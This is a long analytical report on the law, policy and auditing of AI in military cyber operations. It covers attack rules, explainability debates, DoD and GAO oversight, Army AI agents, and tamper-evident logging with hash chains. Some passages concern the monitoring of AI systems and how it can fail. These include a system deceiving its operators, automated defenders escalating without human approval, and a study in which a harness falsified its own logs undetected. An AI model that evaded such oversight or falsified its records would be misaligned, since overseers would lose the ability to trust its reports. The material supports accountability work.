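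Pouw and Pijpers imagine two allied states using the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware disables military systems, but its effects spread to civilian systems with severe consequences. State A regards this as an attack, so it must verify targets and weigh the civilian harm, while State B regards it as an ordinary military operation and accepts only a general duty to take care to spare civilians. The malware is equally opaque to both states, but only State A has to predict its effects in the detail required by the rules on attacks. Pouw and Pijpers warn that this difference could encourage states to design operations that stay just below the threshold for an attack.

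They also assume that most offensive cyber operations happen in peacetime, when other law, such as human rights law, applies instead of the law of armed conflict.

The automated defender in the 02:00 case isolated a server on its own side's network. Isolating the server was not violence against an adversary, so the attack rules did not apply, even though the convoy was late. The commander may have to answer to superiors for relying on the defender, but not under the law on attacks. If the defender had also broken into the intruder's server abroad and destroyed equipment there during an armed conflict, the attack rules would have applied to that action, because they cover violence "in offence or defence".

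### Tests, trust and tainted decisions

After speaking at US Cyber Command's legal conference in April 2026, Boothby set out ten questions for the Lieber Institute, including whether good test results are enough. His answer depends on whether trust comes in degrees. If trust were absolute, a state should never buy a system it could not trust completely. Boothby expects states instead to set a threshold of trust for each use, based on the system's function and the consequences of failure. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a decision to go to war or to use a nuclear weapon might need a ten, and most uses of force a high score.

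The scale is less helpful at the top. No number of passed tests can prove that a system never fails, so requiring a score of ten would in practice ban any system supported only by testing. A single score would also have to cover how the system performs both on familiar traffic and against an enemy who had practised on a copy of it.

Boothby also proposes that testers work from a complete list of what can make an AI system go wrong, including bias, hacking and deception by the system itself. They would check whether the system reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. But Kwik and Van Engers cite computer scientists who argue that nobody can list every way a system might fail at a complex task. A hacked system might also fail to issue the warning.

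A more practical approach is conditional approval, in which the reviewer allows a weapon only in stated circumstances. For an offensive agent, the conditions could name the permitted networks and cap the number of copies. Conditions help only if the reviewer knows the weaknesses and passes them on. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Kwik and Van Engers report that one of the main causes was too little effort during design to discover the system's weaknesses, so its operators did not know about them.

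Boothby also asks whether an unexplained output undermines a human decision that relies on it. He reasons that commanders may assume a system issued by their state is lawful within the limits set by the legal review. That protects a commander who follows the instructions for using it, but it doesn't remove the duty to verify the target. Suppose an AI system identifies a server as part of an enemy headquarters. If analysts confirm this from intercepted messages, the system has only provided a tip, and its reasoning hardly matters to the lawfulness of attacking that server. If the system's output is the only evidence, a human's approval doesn't make the decision any better founded than that output.

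### Wood's case for prediction over explanation

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that forces overrate explanations. His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. Responsible use requires a person who can predict how the system will behave in given conditions and who knows when not to rely on it.
2. A person can make such predictions without an explanation. Soldiers learn when a missile's seeker will fail without learning how to build one.
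3. Explanations add little during an operation. If the system acts without supervision, nobody is there to read them. If someone is supervising it, a short explanation may mislead and a long one takes too much time.
4. Explanations can do harm, because commanders may conclude that anyone who can read them can supervise the system, or may treat "explainable" as a box to tick.
5. Forces should therefore put close teamwork between people and systems first, and use explanations mainly for design and for finding faults.

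Wood's model for this teamwork is a military dog and its handler. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a good handler knows when the dog will misbehave, and can predict this better than an animal psychologist who has just met it. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but doubts that a written description would let a stranger do the same.

He also cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing 290 people. He argues that the ship's combat system could probably have been made explainable, but that the causes were overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad communication. The case is good evidence that an explainable system isn't enough, but it doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary.

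Kwik and Van Engers agree with Wood more than their conclusion suggests. They don't expect commanders to study an algorithm in the field, and they think knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough there. Like Wood, they want engineers to interpret the algorithm during development. They go further than Wood by holding that the law requires a state to be able to find out why a weapon failed.

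### The handler on the night shift

Wood's second premise fits the 02:00 case fairly well. An operator who had worked with the defender for a year might know that it overreacts whenever someone installs new software, and might call the logistics staff before reading anything on the screen. The Sandia analysts mostly ignored the explanations they were given, which is also evidence for Wood's view.

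But a dog handler works with the same dog each day, whereas engineers may retrain the defender overnight and leave its operator with a different model under the same name. Wood sets aside systems that keep learning in the field, but ordinary updates cause a milder version of the same problem. A dog handler can also often see the dog tense before it bites, while the operator learns of the isolation only after it has happened.

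The third premise is weaker in this case because Wood is mainly writing about combat, where a supervisor may have seconds to stop a strike. At 02:00 the action is over but can be reversed, and the operator has minutes to respond. Even a crude explanation, such as "abnormal outgoing traffic to a new address", would give the operator something to check by telephone.

Wood is right that explanations are useless during an operation if an offensive agent works out of contact. But a commander who rarely uses the agent, and each time on an unfamiliar network, can't rely on his alternative, which is to know it as a handler knows a dog. If the agent erases itself, as ECHOTRIBBLE's would, engineers can't use its explanations to find faults afterwards either. Wood's first premise then counts against using the agent at all, unless strict limits make its effects predictable without knowledge of its choices.

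Wood assumes throughout that forces act in good faith and test thoroughly. His argument is much less reassuring about a force that doesn't, because outsiders would have neither an explanation nor a trusted handler to consult.

### Are people easier to explain?

Human operators make mistakes too, and Boothby expects them to make more as the pace of war increases. He suggests the important difference is that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's errors. With an AI system, this may be impossible to do in time, or at all. Wood points out that people are opaque too, since they often can't say how they know something.

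Both have a point, but an investigator can examine a person and a model in different ways. An officer who isolated the server can describe what happened that night, face cross-examination and accept blame. But the officer may be wrong about their own reasons, and the investigator cannot rerun their 02:00 decision with one fact changed. An investigator who has the stored model and its exact inputs can rerun the model's decision this way thousands of times. The difference Boothby identifies therefore depends partly on whether the force kept the right version and records.

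Comparing average error rates also misses how errors cluster. Suppose an officer at each of 200 bases has an independent 1 percent chance per night of wrongly isolating a vital server. That averages two mistakes a night, and more than ten on the same night would be extremely rare. Now suppose all the bases use one model that makes the mistake on only one night in 200, but at every base at once. The average falls to one a night, so a supplier could truthfully claim to have halved the error rate, even though all 200 bases would lose a vital server on the same night.

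Armed forces may also owe people an explanation for ethical rather than statistical reasons. In *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026), published on the Australian defence site The Forge, Nicholas Carroll writes that commanders must be able to justify their decisions to superiors, political leaders and the public. A commander can justify relying on a system by its record, as a doctor can with a blood test, but a general reason to trust the system may not satisfy the family of someone killed because of one output. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection could decline if forces substitute probabilities for the judgements the law requires. Proportionality is the clearest example of such a judgement, because no test can measure whether civilian harm is "excessive".

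### Responsibility for what nobody can explain

When an unexplained decision breaks the law, opacity makes it much harder to punish a person than to hold a state responsible. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, including awareness that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A user who did not know what an agent might do could truthfully deny having that awareness.

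Kwik and Van Engers use a civilian case to illustrate the problem of proving intent. In 2017, an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a trader whose software had manipulated markets with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for software that did this. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the software had learned the tactic by itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Similarly, an officer who tells an agent to "disable enemy logistics" may never have intended it to attack a hospital's server in doing so. Unless the law also punishes recklessness, commanders could benefit from not knowing how their systems work.

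State responsibility depends less on anyone's state of mind. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* argues that AI raises no unique problem for state responsibility and that the difficulties come from older gaps, such as the unclear legal effect of mistakes. There is more dispute over whether a state must intend to use force to violate Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which bans the use of force between states. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* acknowledges that most commentators require intent, but argues from state practice that responsibility is objective. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) expects opacity to strengthen the law's shift from intentions to effects. On this view, a victim state could make a claim without explaining the model, but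 would still have to establish whose model it was.

### Deeks's double black box

The rules above are of little use if nobody outside the force can check whether it follows them. Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, describes the problem in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. The inner box is a model that its users can't understand, and the outer box is a national security institution that keeps its decisions secret. In the United States, officials and institutions with access to secret programmes are supposed to check those decisions on the public's behalf. Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from her 2025 book, explains how AI weakens each of these checks.

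Government lawyers can ask a human official which factors mattered in a decision, but they can't question a model in the same way, and they may be unable to trace the data a contractor trained it on. Engineers then make some legal choices when they decide what the system should prioritise. Members of Congress already struggle to oversee complex secret programmes, and few knew much about AI before mid-2023. Courts rarely hear such cases and tend to defer to the executive when they do. Leaks and disputes between agencies, which sometimes expose bad policy, also become less effective.

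After a drone strike, secrecy may prevent outsiders from learning whether the Defense Department or the CIA carried it out. If AI contributed, even insiders may not know whether to blame the data, the supplier or the officer who approved the strike. Deeks calls this combination "double unaccountability".

She argues from how institutions work and doesn't measure how often AI causes oversight to fail. Part of her argument is well grounded in earlier failures, though. Intelligence officials once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the court that supervised them, even though no neural network was involved.

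Deeks proposes a law, modelled on the covert action statute, on high-risk national security AI, and regular reports to Congress like those on offensive cyber operations. She also sees allies and technology companies as possible checks, because they sometimes know about secret systems and can refuse to cooperate. But companies that sell these systems have a conflict of interest.

### Automated replies that start or widen a conflict

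Secrecy and opacity are especially dangerous when systems respond to one another. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, believed that most cyber defences at the time only protected their own networks, but expected some states to automate counter-attacks. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, list automated responses to cyber attack among the ways AI could start a war.

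In a hypothetical case, an agent from State A maps a network in State B through a server it has hijacked in State C. State B's defender misclassifies the mapping as the start of an attack and disables that server. State C's defender detects the break-in and disables a server in State B. If the systems respond every two seconds and a duty officer needs ten minutes to understand the first alert, they could exchange 300 responses before anyone intervenes.

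Limiting each system to a response of equal strength might not prevent escalation. If each system overestimates the strength of the attack it received by 10 percent and matches that estimate, the twentieth response comes after 40 seconds and is nearly seven times as strong as the first attack (1.1^20 ≈ 6.7).

The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and the response must be necessary and proportionate. Mapping a network falls far short of an armed attack. State B may therefore have acted unlawfully, although not every hostile cyber operation amounts to a use of force. States that act in self-defence must also report to the Security Council immediately, and it is unclear what State B could truthfully report. Its logs might contain only a score, a threshold and an address in State C. Only State A could know that its agent was mapping the network, and even it might not know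 at once, just as OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face.

Deeks and colleagues distinguish a state that is unwilling to explain its use of force from one that is unable to. Rivals would have trouble telling the two apart. They also point out that a system designed to give its reasons could help a state explain itself better than it can today. A simpler safeguard would be a written rule that lets the defender block traffic automatically but requires a named person to approve any action on a foreign machine. Waiting for approval takes time, and a state that fears a faster opponent may reject the delay.

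### Law, facts and acceptable risk

Some of these disputes are legal, so better technology won't settle them. States have to decide whether loss of function counts as damage, whether an unintended use of force breaches the UN Charter, and whether a duty to investigate violations includes a duty to use systems they can investigate. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*, Kwik is on a team drafting a manual on the law of AI in warfare between 2025 and 2027. Such a manual can influence states but isn't legally binding.

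Wood's central claim is empirical, so researchers could test it. They could ask two groups of operators to predict a defender's next decisions. One group would have three months' experience with the defender but no explanations, and the other would be new to it but receive explanations. Repeating the test after an update would show how much of the first group's advantage survives retraining. Wood supports his claim with an analogy, which justifies running the experiment but does not show that the claim is true.

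How much risk of failure a force should accept depends on who would be harmed and whether the damage can be reversed. Most forces could probably tolerate a 0.1 percent chance of wrongly isolating one of their own laptops, because someone can reconnect it. The same chance of disabling a server that a hospital shares with an enemy headquarters puts the risk on patients who have no say in it. A force can reasonably use a system it can't explain for reversible actions on its own network. The law already demands more for attacks. A commander who can't predict the likely effects well enough to weigh the civilian harm should not launch the attack, however good the system's average record is.

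## Official documents: what armed forces require and what auditors have found

The law of armed conflict has no rule about logging. In the 02:00 case, the defender's records will exist only if an internal rule or a contract required them, or a careful engineer decided to keep them. Several armed forces have published rules that use words such as "traceable" and "auditable", and what the investigator can demand depends on the details of those rules.

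### Understanding a system and recording its decisions

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reprinted them in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The "Traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation".

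Despite its name, this principle is mainly about understanding. It mentions records of how people designed the system and where its data came from, but a force could keep all of these without recording any decisions. The investigator could ask for the defender's design documents, but the principle doesn't clearly require anyone to have saved what the defender received at 02:00. Two other principles help a little. "Reliable" requires testing throughout a system's life, and "Governable" requires the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

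The principles apply to the department's AI in general, so they cover cyber operations. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports that the principles are based on a memorandum from the secretary of defense. A second memorandum in 2021 added six "tenets" for putting them into practice. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were "not a department instruction" but something the department had signalled people should implement (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

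### Directive 3000.09 leaves out cyber

Directive 3000.09 carries more weight because it sets policy for the whole department. It requires weapon designers to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", in proportion to the possible consequences of failure. The requirement covers both records and understanding. But "relevant personnel" could mean the unit that runs the system, whereas auditability requires review by someone other than the operator.

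The directive's procedures are more useful to an auditor than this wording. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms or intended environment differ substantially from what the officials approved. The armed services must also monitor for changes in a weapon's design or environment that call for more testing. If this last rule had applied to the 02:00 defender, installing the new logistics software might have triggered a retest.

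The directive didn't apply, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" and any system that isn't a weapon. An offensive agent like the one planned under ECHOTRIBBLE also falls under the cyber exclusion. The directive therefore doesn't require senior officials to sign off on software that selects which servers to disable, even if one of those servers supports a hospital, though it may require their signatures for a missile battery that selects its own targets. Other rules, such as those on legal reviews, may still apply to the software.

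The 2023 text may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the department has issued it since.

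A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credits the existing directive with ensuring that people can stop weapons and that weapons withstand an enemy's manipulation. An automated defender needs both properties too, so the revision could also be an opportunity to extend some of the rules to cyber.

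CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that the department should treat the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right. If the update adopted that definition, some software that only recommends targets might fall under the directive. The directive would still not cover cyber capabilities unless the department also removed the exclusion.

### NATO, Britain, China and Russia

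NATO's members agreed on six principles of responsible use in the alliance's 2021 AI strategy and kept them in the 2024 revision. One principle, "explainability and traceability", is that people should be able to understand and review AI applications to an appropriate degree. The principles are a political commitment that each country carries out through its own rules.

Britain's main text is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It is mandatory for the ministry and the armed forces and applies to AI across defence, not only to weapons. It builds on an earlier British principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand a system and its outputs, and that designers must plan for this from the start. The directive also requires teams to document how they assessed ethical risks.

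| Text | Records | Understanding | Force | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ethical principles (2020) | Design, methods and data sources | Yes | Policy set by memorandum | Covered |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "Auditable" technologies and data sources | Yes | Binding within the department | Excluded |
| NATO principles (2021) | In general terms | Yes | Political commitment | Covered as part of defence AI |
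| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Risk assessments, among others | Yes | Binding within UK defence | Covered as part of defence AI |

The American wording in the table doesn't name the items that the investigator needs most, such as the exact input, the threshold and the model version. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a more precise instruction from the department, which took effect on 8 September 2026. Teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. The record goes into a package of evidence that accompanies the software.

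This instruction covers developing software, not using it in operations. It would let the investigator find out which AI model, if any, a programmer had used to write part of the defender's code, but not which version of the defender was running at 02:00. A similar rule for operations would only need to extend the list to each consequential action.

China and Russia have said less about records. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China called for weapon systems to remain under human control and for people to be able to suspend them at any time. Russia has argued in United Nations talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. Neither position commits the country to keeping a record that an outsider could inspect. Marijan points out that rivals have sometimes exchanged sensitive military information, such as how many nuclear delivery systems they have. Those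 counts are useful to the other side and don't reveal how the weapons work. A count of AI agents would be less useful because it would reveal little about what the agents might do.

### The 2026 change of priorities

In January 2026, the department issued a new AI strategy that prioritized speed. According to GAO, the strategy set new timelines for AI development, called for an "AI first" force, and directed the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions. In a speech that month, Hegseth argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

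The strategy also changed what the department means by "Responsible AI", its term for AI that follows the ethical principles. Under the new meaning, the department is to use models free from usage policies (conditions set by the supplier) that might limit lawful military applications. It is also to treat a model's "objectivity" as a primary criterion when buying. Removing usage policies prevents a company from vetoing a lawful operation, which a government can reasonably want. It also weakens one of the few outside checks on secret systems, because a supplier with no say over how a force uses its model has less reason to ask about that use.

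The strategy left much of the older structure in place. GAO still treats the 2020 principles and the 2021 tenets as part of the department's approach. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer still leads on responsible use, and the services and agencies still have to carry it out. In August 2025, that officer had already moved from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the lower-ranking under secretary for research and engineering.

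NSPM-11 followed in June and replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Edwards (2026), in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*, lists its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance concerns reliable and controllable systems. Accountability, in Edwards's summary, means banning the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. These limits on government use of AI are important, but they wouldn't help anyone establish why a server went offline.

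Military doctrine is also moving towards letting AI start actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but has not released. The document envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a person initiates them now. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice.

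### What GAO found

GAO published its review on 14 October 2026. Its auditors examined the department's guidance, interviewed officials, and surveyed ten department components about one AI use case each. The cases included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The department had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026, so the survey covered fewer than 3 percent of them.

According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, a majority of the ten had taken at least initial steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets. KJZZ reports some less reassuring answers:

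- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said the requirements for their system did not align with the tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

The six teams that found risks are not necessarily a bad sign, since the purpose of looking for risks is to find them. The three that didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because a team can't later recover records it never arranged to keep. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, so these teams may still decide on monitoring before deployment. GAO also selected the cases, so the answers can't be used as an estimate for the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 7 and 65 percent.

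GAO's evidence about the central office is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In 2022, the department planned 64 pieces of work to put its principles into practice, and 29 were still unfinished in April 2026.

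The working council where the department's components discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four components told GAO that they had difficulties during that time that collaboration might have eased. The council has met since, but had no charter defining its members' duties or how often it should meet. Marijan cites researchers who ask whether the people expected to provide oversight have the skills and motivation for it. The three people in a central office may have both, but they can't examine many of the 378 use cases closely.

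GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days later. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations, one about which organisations are responsible for which AI activities and the other about identifying the AI workforce.

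The department's response to older recommendations raises doubt about how quickly the new ones will have an effect. GAO's follow-up on the workforce records that the department partially agreed, planned to label AI jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money. By September 2025, the department had provided no further information. But GAO had also recommended a process for keeping the department's AI strategy up to date, and it considered that recommendation met after the department introduced yearly reviews in March 2024.

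### Auditing an institution and auditing a decision

GAO audited the department as an institution, using guidance, staffing figures and officials' answers to assess whether it is organised to use AI responsibly. An audit of a decision would instead start with one event, such as the isolation of the logistics server, and establish what the system received, what it did and who had authorised it.

Either audit can succeed where the other fails. The division could fill all ten posts and the council could meet every month, while the defender's software overwrote its logs after a week. A unit with no responsible-AI staff might still have a careful engineer who kept complete records. Military cyber operations need both kinds of audit, because an institutional audit can identify missing rules and an audit of a decision can show whether people followed the existing ones.

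An inspector could combine them by picking 60 isolations at random and asking the unit to reconstruct each one from its records. If the unit reconstructed all 60, the 3/n rule would put the share it couldn't reconstruct below about 5 percent. This would be much more informative than a survey answer about whether monitoring exists.

On 16 September 2026, witnesses discussed audits of decisions before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. They spoke about military AI in general, mostly targeting. According to Military Times, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged lawmakers to consider whether people can audit a system's decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is. He warned that small changes in the input to a statistical system can produce very different outputs, and that people may struggle to reconstruct how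 a complex system reached a recommendation.

Chapa's warning combines two problems. The computation may be too complicated for anyone to interpret, or nobody may have kept the exact input. A rule can fix only the second problem. If a small difference in the input can reverse a statistical system's output, an approximate copy isn't good enough, so the rule should be stricter for these systems than for ordinary software.

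Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. She asked for tests of whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure, and whether people can trace its decisions throughout its life. In the 02:00 case, a log entry that read "approved by duty officer, 02:00:04" would show who pressed the button, but not whether the officer had time to read anything first. To show that, the log would also need to record what was on the screen and for how long.

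Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon add information about AI to its annual reports on civilian casualties. The law that requires these reports does not specifically require the department to identify whether AI contributed to an incident. The change would be fairly small, and it would at least make someone consider whether AI had contributed. For cyber operations, it would help only where an operation had harmed civilians and the department had recognised the harm. The department's system for recognising harm has weakened. A review by its inspector general, released in May, found that staff had left or moved elsewhere, funding for a data platform on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

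The strike on the school in Minab shows the kind of information outsiders lack. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had helped identify the school as a target. The Pentagon had still not released its investigative findings when the commission met six months later. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch testified that information about military AI has often come from reporters and whistleblowers rather than government disclosures. Her testimony fits Deeks's description of a double black box.

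Congress could require better records or tests through the annual defence authorisation act. The fiscal year 2027 act was not final in October 2026. Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with the authority to run its own operational tests, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This would bring testing closer to the people who know how they intend to use the systems. But the command would also want to field those systems, so it might be less willing than an independent tester to accept a critical result.

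### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command is already working out in practice how much checking its AI agents need. Its Task Force Lexington began in April 2026 with agents for a few jobs, including data engineer and exploitation analyst, and has since expanded to map the roles of a whole cyber protection team. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said on 12 October that the agents work on missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network" (MeriTalk, 2026).

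Ceder reports in Military Times that each agent has the same work role as a human and that the command trains it for that role. This could help an investigator, who could compare what the agent did with the role's list of duties. It would help more if every agent also had its own login. OpenAI's investigators had trouble identifying agents that shared a credential, and an Army log that recorded only "network analyst" could cause the same problem.

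The agents' teams check in with human teams daily, people review the agents' work, and the command retrains agents when necessary. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may perform unsupervised. Eubank says a human is in the loop for all work for now.

However, "in the loop" could describe quite different arrangements. If a person must approve each isolation beforehand, someone has a chance to keep the logistics server online and the convoy on time. If people only review the agent's work at 08:00 each morning, the server could be offline for six hours before anyone looks, which would delay the convoy. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that humans check the agent's work every day.

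Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or roughly 125 working days. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it, a person would need more than 12 working days to check what the agent produced in two. Unless checking is much quicker than that, people must either check only part of the output or fall behind. The Army may have a good answer, such as checking a random sample, but the agent's speed makes it important to know how its work is checked.

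Retraining also complicates the board's task, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. A board that allows a task to run unsupervised should therefore limit its approval to a specific version and decide again after retraining.

Project Griffin aims for more autonomy than Task Force Lexington's present arrangement. The Army chose two companies from more than 100 submissions to work first on responding to intrusions. Pugh, the Army's cyber advisor, described the aim as "an autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator", or one made together with the operator. In the autonomous version, the important human decision comes when somebody sets the parameters, perhaps months before the system acts. An investigator would then need the history of those settings at least as much as an account of what the duty operator did during the intrusion.

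Almost all public information about these agents comes from officials' speeches and documents inviting companies to bid. The command's statements may be accurate, but outsiders can't check the quality of the agents' work, the evidence the board requires, or how long the command keeps its records. Eubank's reported remarks didn't include how many tasks the board has released to run unsupervised or how often a human check has led to a correction. Publishing those two figures would tell outsiders a good deal without helping an enemy much.

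## Engineering: records and procedures that make a decision auditable

The investigator of the 02:00 case can use only the records the force chose to keep before anything went wrong. Seven kinds of record would cover most of what the investigator needs. The entries below are invented examples and assume that the defender acted without human approval.

| Part of the record | Entry for 02:00 | Question it answers |
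|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | The defender's full list of numbers, including a detector score of 0.91 | What information did the system have? |
| Model and configuration | Defender version 4.2, threshold 0.85, set by a named officer in March | Which system decided, and who set its limits? |
| Instructions | The standing order and written rules, plus the full prompt if a language-model agent took part | What was the system's task, and on whose authority? |
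| Tool calls and results | Command to close the server's network port, and the switch's reply | What did the system do, and did it work? |
| Alternatives scored | Isolate the server −2.1, block one address −2.3, do nothing −6.0 | How close was the decision? |
| Human approvals | None that night, only a general approval from March | Who agreed to what? |
| Time from a trusted clock | 02:00:04, from a clock the defender can't change | In what order did things happen? |

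The recorded inputs have to be the ones the model received. If the logistics staff registered the depot's address at 08:00, a search at noon would show a familiar destination, even though the defender had received it as new.

The scores for the alternatives take almost no storage space and can be very informative. Blocking one address scored nearly as well as isolating the server and would have left the movement orders available. An investigator could recommend a written rule to choose the milder action whenever two scores are this close.

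### Approvals and claims that someone can check

Standards for these records are still being drafted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses an Internet Engineering Task Force draft that sets seven minimum fields for an agent's audit log. The fields include the requested action but not its details, so a log could record "isolate" without naming the server and still meet the minimum.

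Approvals need the same precision. In Zhao's main example, a firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" before one such email, but the agent wrote that entry itself. A separate server issues the firm's permissions, and its log shows no permission for that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email was sent without a permission, which contradicts the firm's claim. An approval for the 02:00 defender should name the action and the server it affects, and the defender should be unable to write the approval itself.

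According to Zhao, a claim is auditable only if four things are fixed before the check: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, the claim "A person approves every isolation" would become something like "every server isolation on this network in March had prior approval naming that server, under version 3 of the policy". The approval system and the network switches would supply the records.

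The verdict can be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One unapproved isolation contradicts the claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor has to show that no isolation is missing from the records. If the approval system lost an hour of its log, any isolation in that hour is undecidable, and the auditor reports the loss as a separate failing. Zhao's example is a teaching case, and nobody has yet tested the method on real audits.

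### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Anyone with enough access to a log can edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short number and gives a different number if the data change. Each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry, and keeps the last two digits. The starting value is 10. The first entry is the detector's score, written as 91, so 10 × 7 + 91 = 161, and its hash is 61. Suppose the officer had orders to keep the threshold at 0.90 but set it at 0.85, and later changes the second entry to hide this.

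| Entry | Value | Original hash | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detector score | 91 | 61 | 61 |
| 2. Threshold | 85, changed to 90 | 12 | 17 |
| 3. Number of the isolated server | 7 | 91 | 26 |
| 4. Minutes until the operator opened the alert | 4 | 41 | 86 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 17 for the second entry, finds 12 in the log, and knows that something has changed. If the officer replaces the 12 with 17, the third entry no longer matches.

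The toy function is easy to defeat. Changing the server number from 7 to 72 would bring the third hash back to 91 and hide the edit from there on. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, and nobody knows a feasible way to find such a substitute entry for them.

The officer can still recalculate every hash to the end, which makes the forged chain consistent, with a final hash of 86. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 41, somewhere else can detect the forgery. Deleting the fourth entry would also leave a consistent chain, ending in 91. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) therefore requires systems to save the latest hash regularly outside the logging process, for example in storage that cannot be overwritten.

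The deposit must also be outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log within the operator's domain still requires trust in the operator. A military unit could send its hashes to an inspector in another command. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so sending one every minute would use about 46 kilobytes a day. The inspector could add a signed timestamp, which would prove that the log's contents existed by then. The unit could still rewrite entries made since the last deposit.

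A secret key can protect those recent entries. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including deletion, reordering and forged hashes. The software detected all 500 attempts, but the logs had only ten entries each and the simulated attacker never had the key. An intruder who takes over the logging machine may get the key. In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey proposed that the machine derive a new key after each entry and destroy the old one, so that an intruder who arrives at 02:10 can't forge the entries from 02:00.

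### Records that were false from the start

A hash chain protects a false entry just as well as a true one. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with a harness, the software that passes messages between a language model and its tools and usually writes the log. They gave the harness a hash chain and made the harness falsify its own records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced, and the chain verified in all 28.

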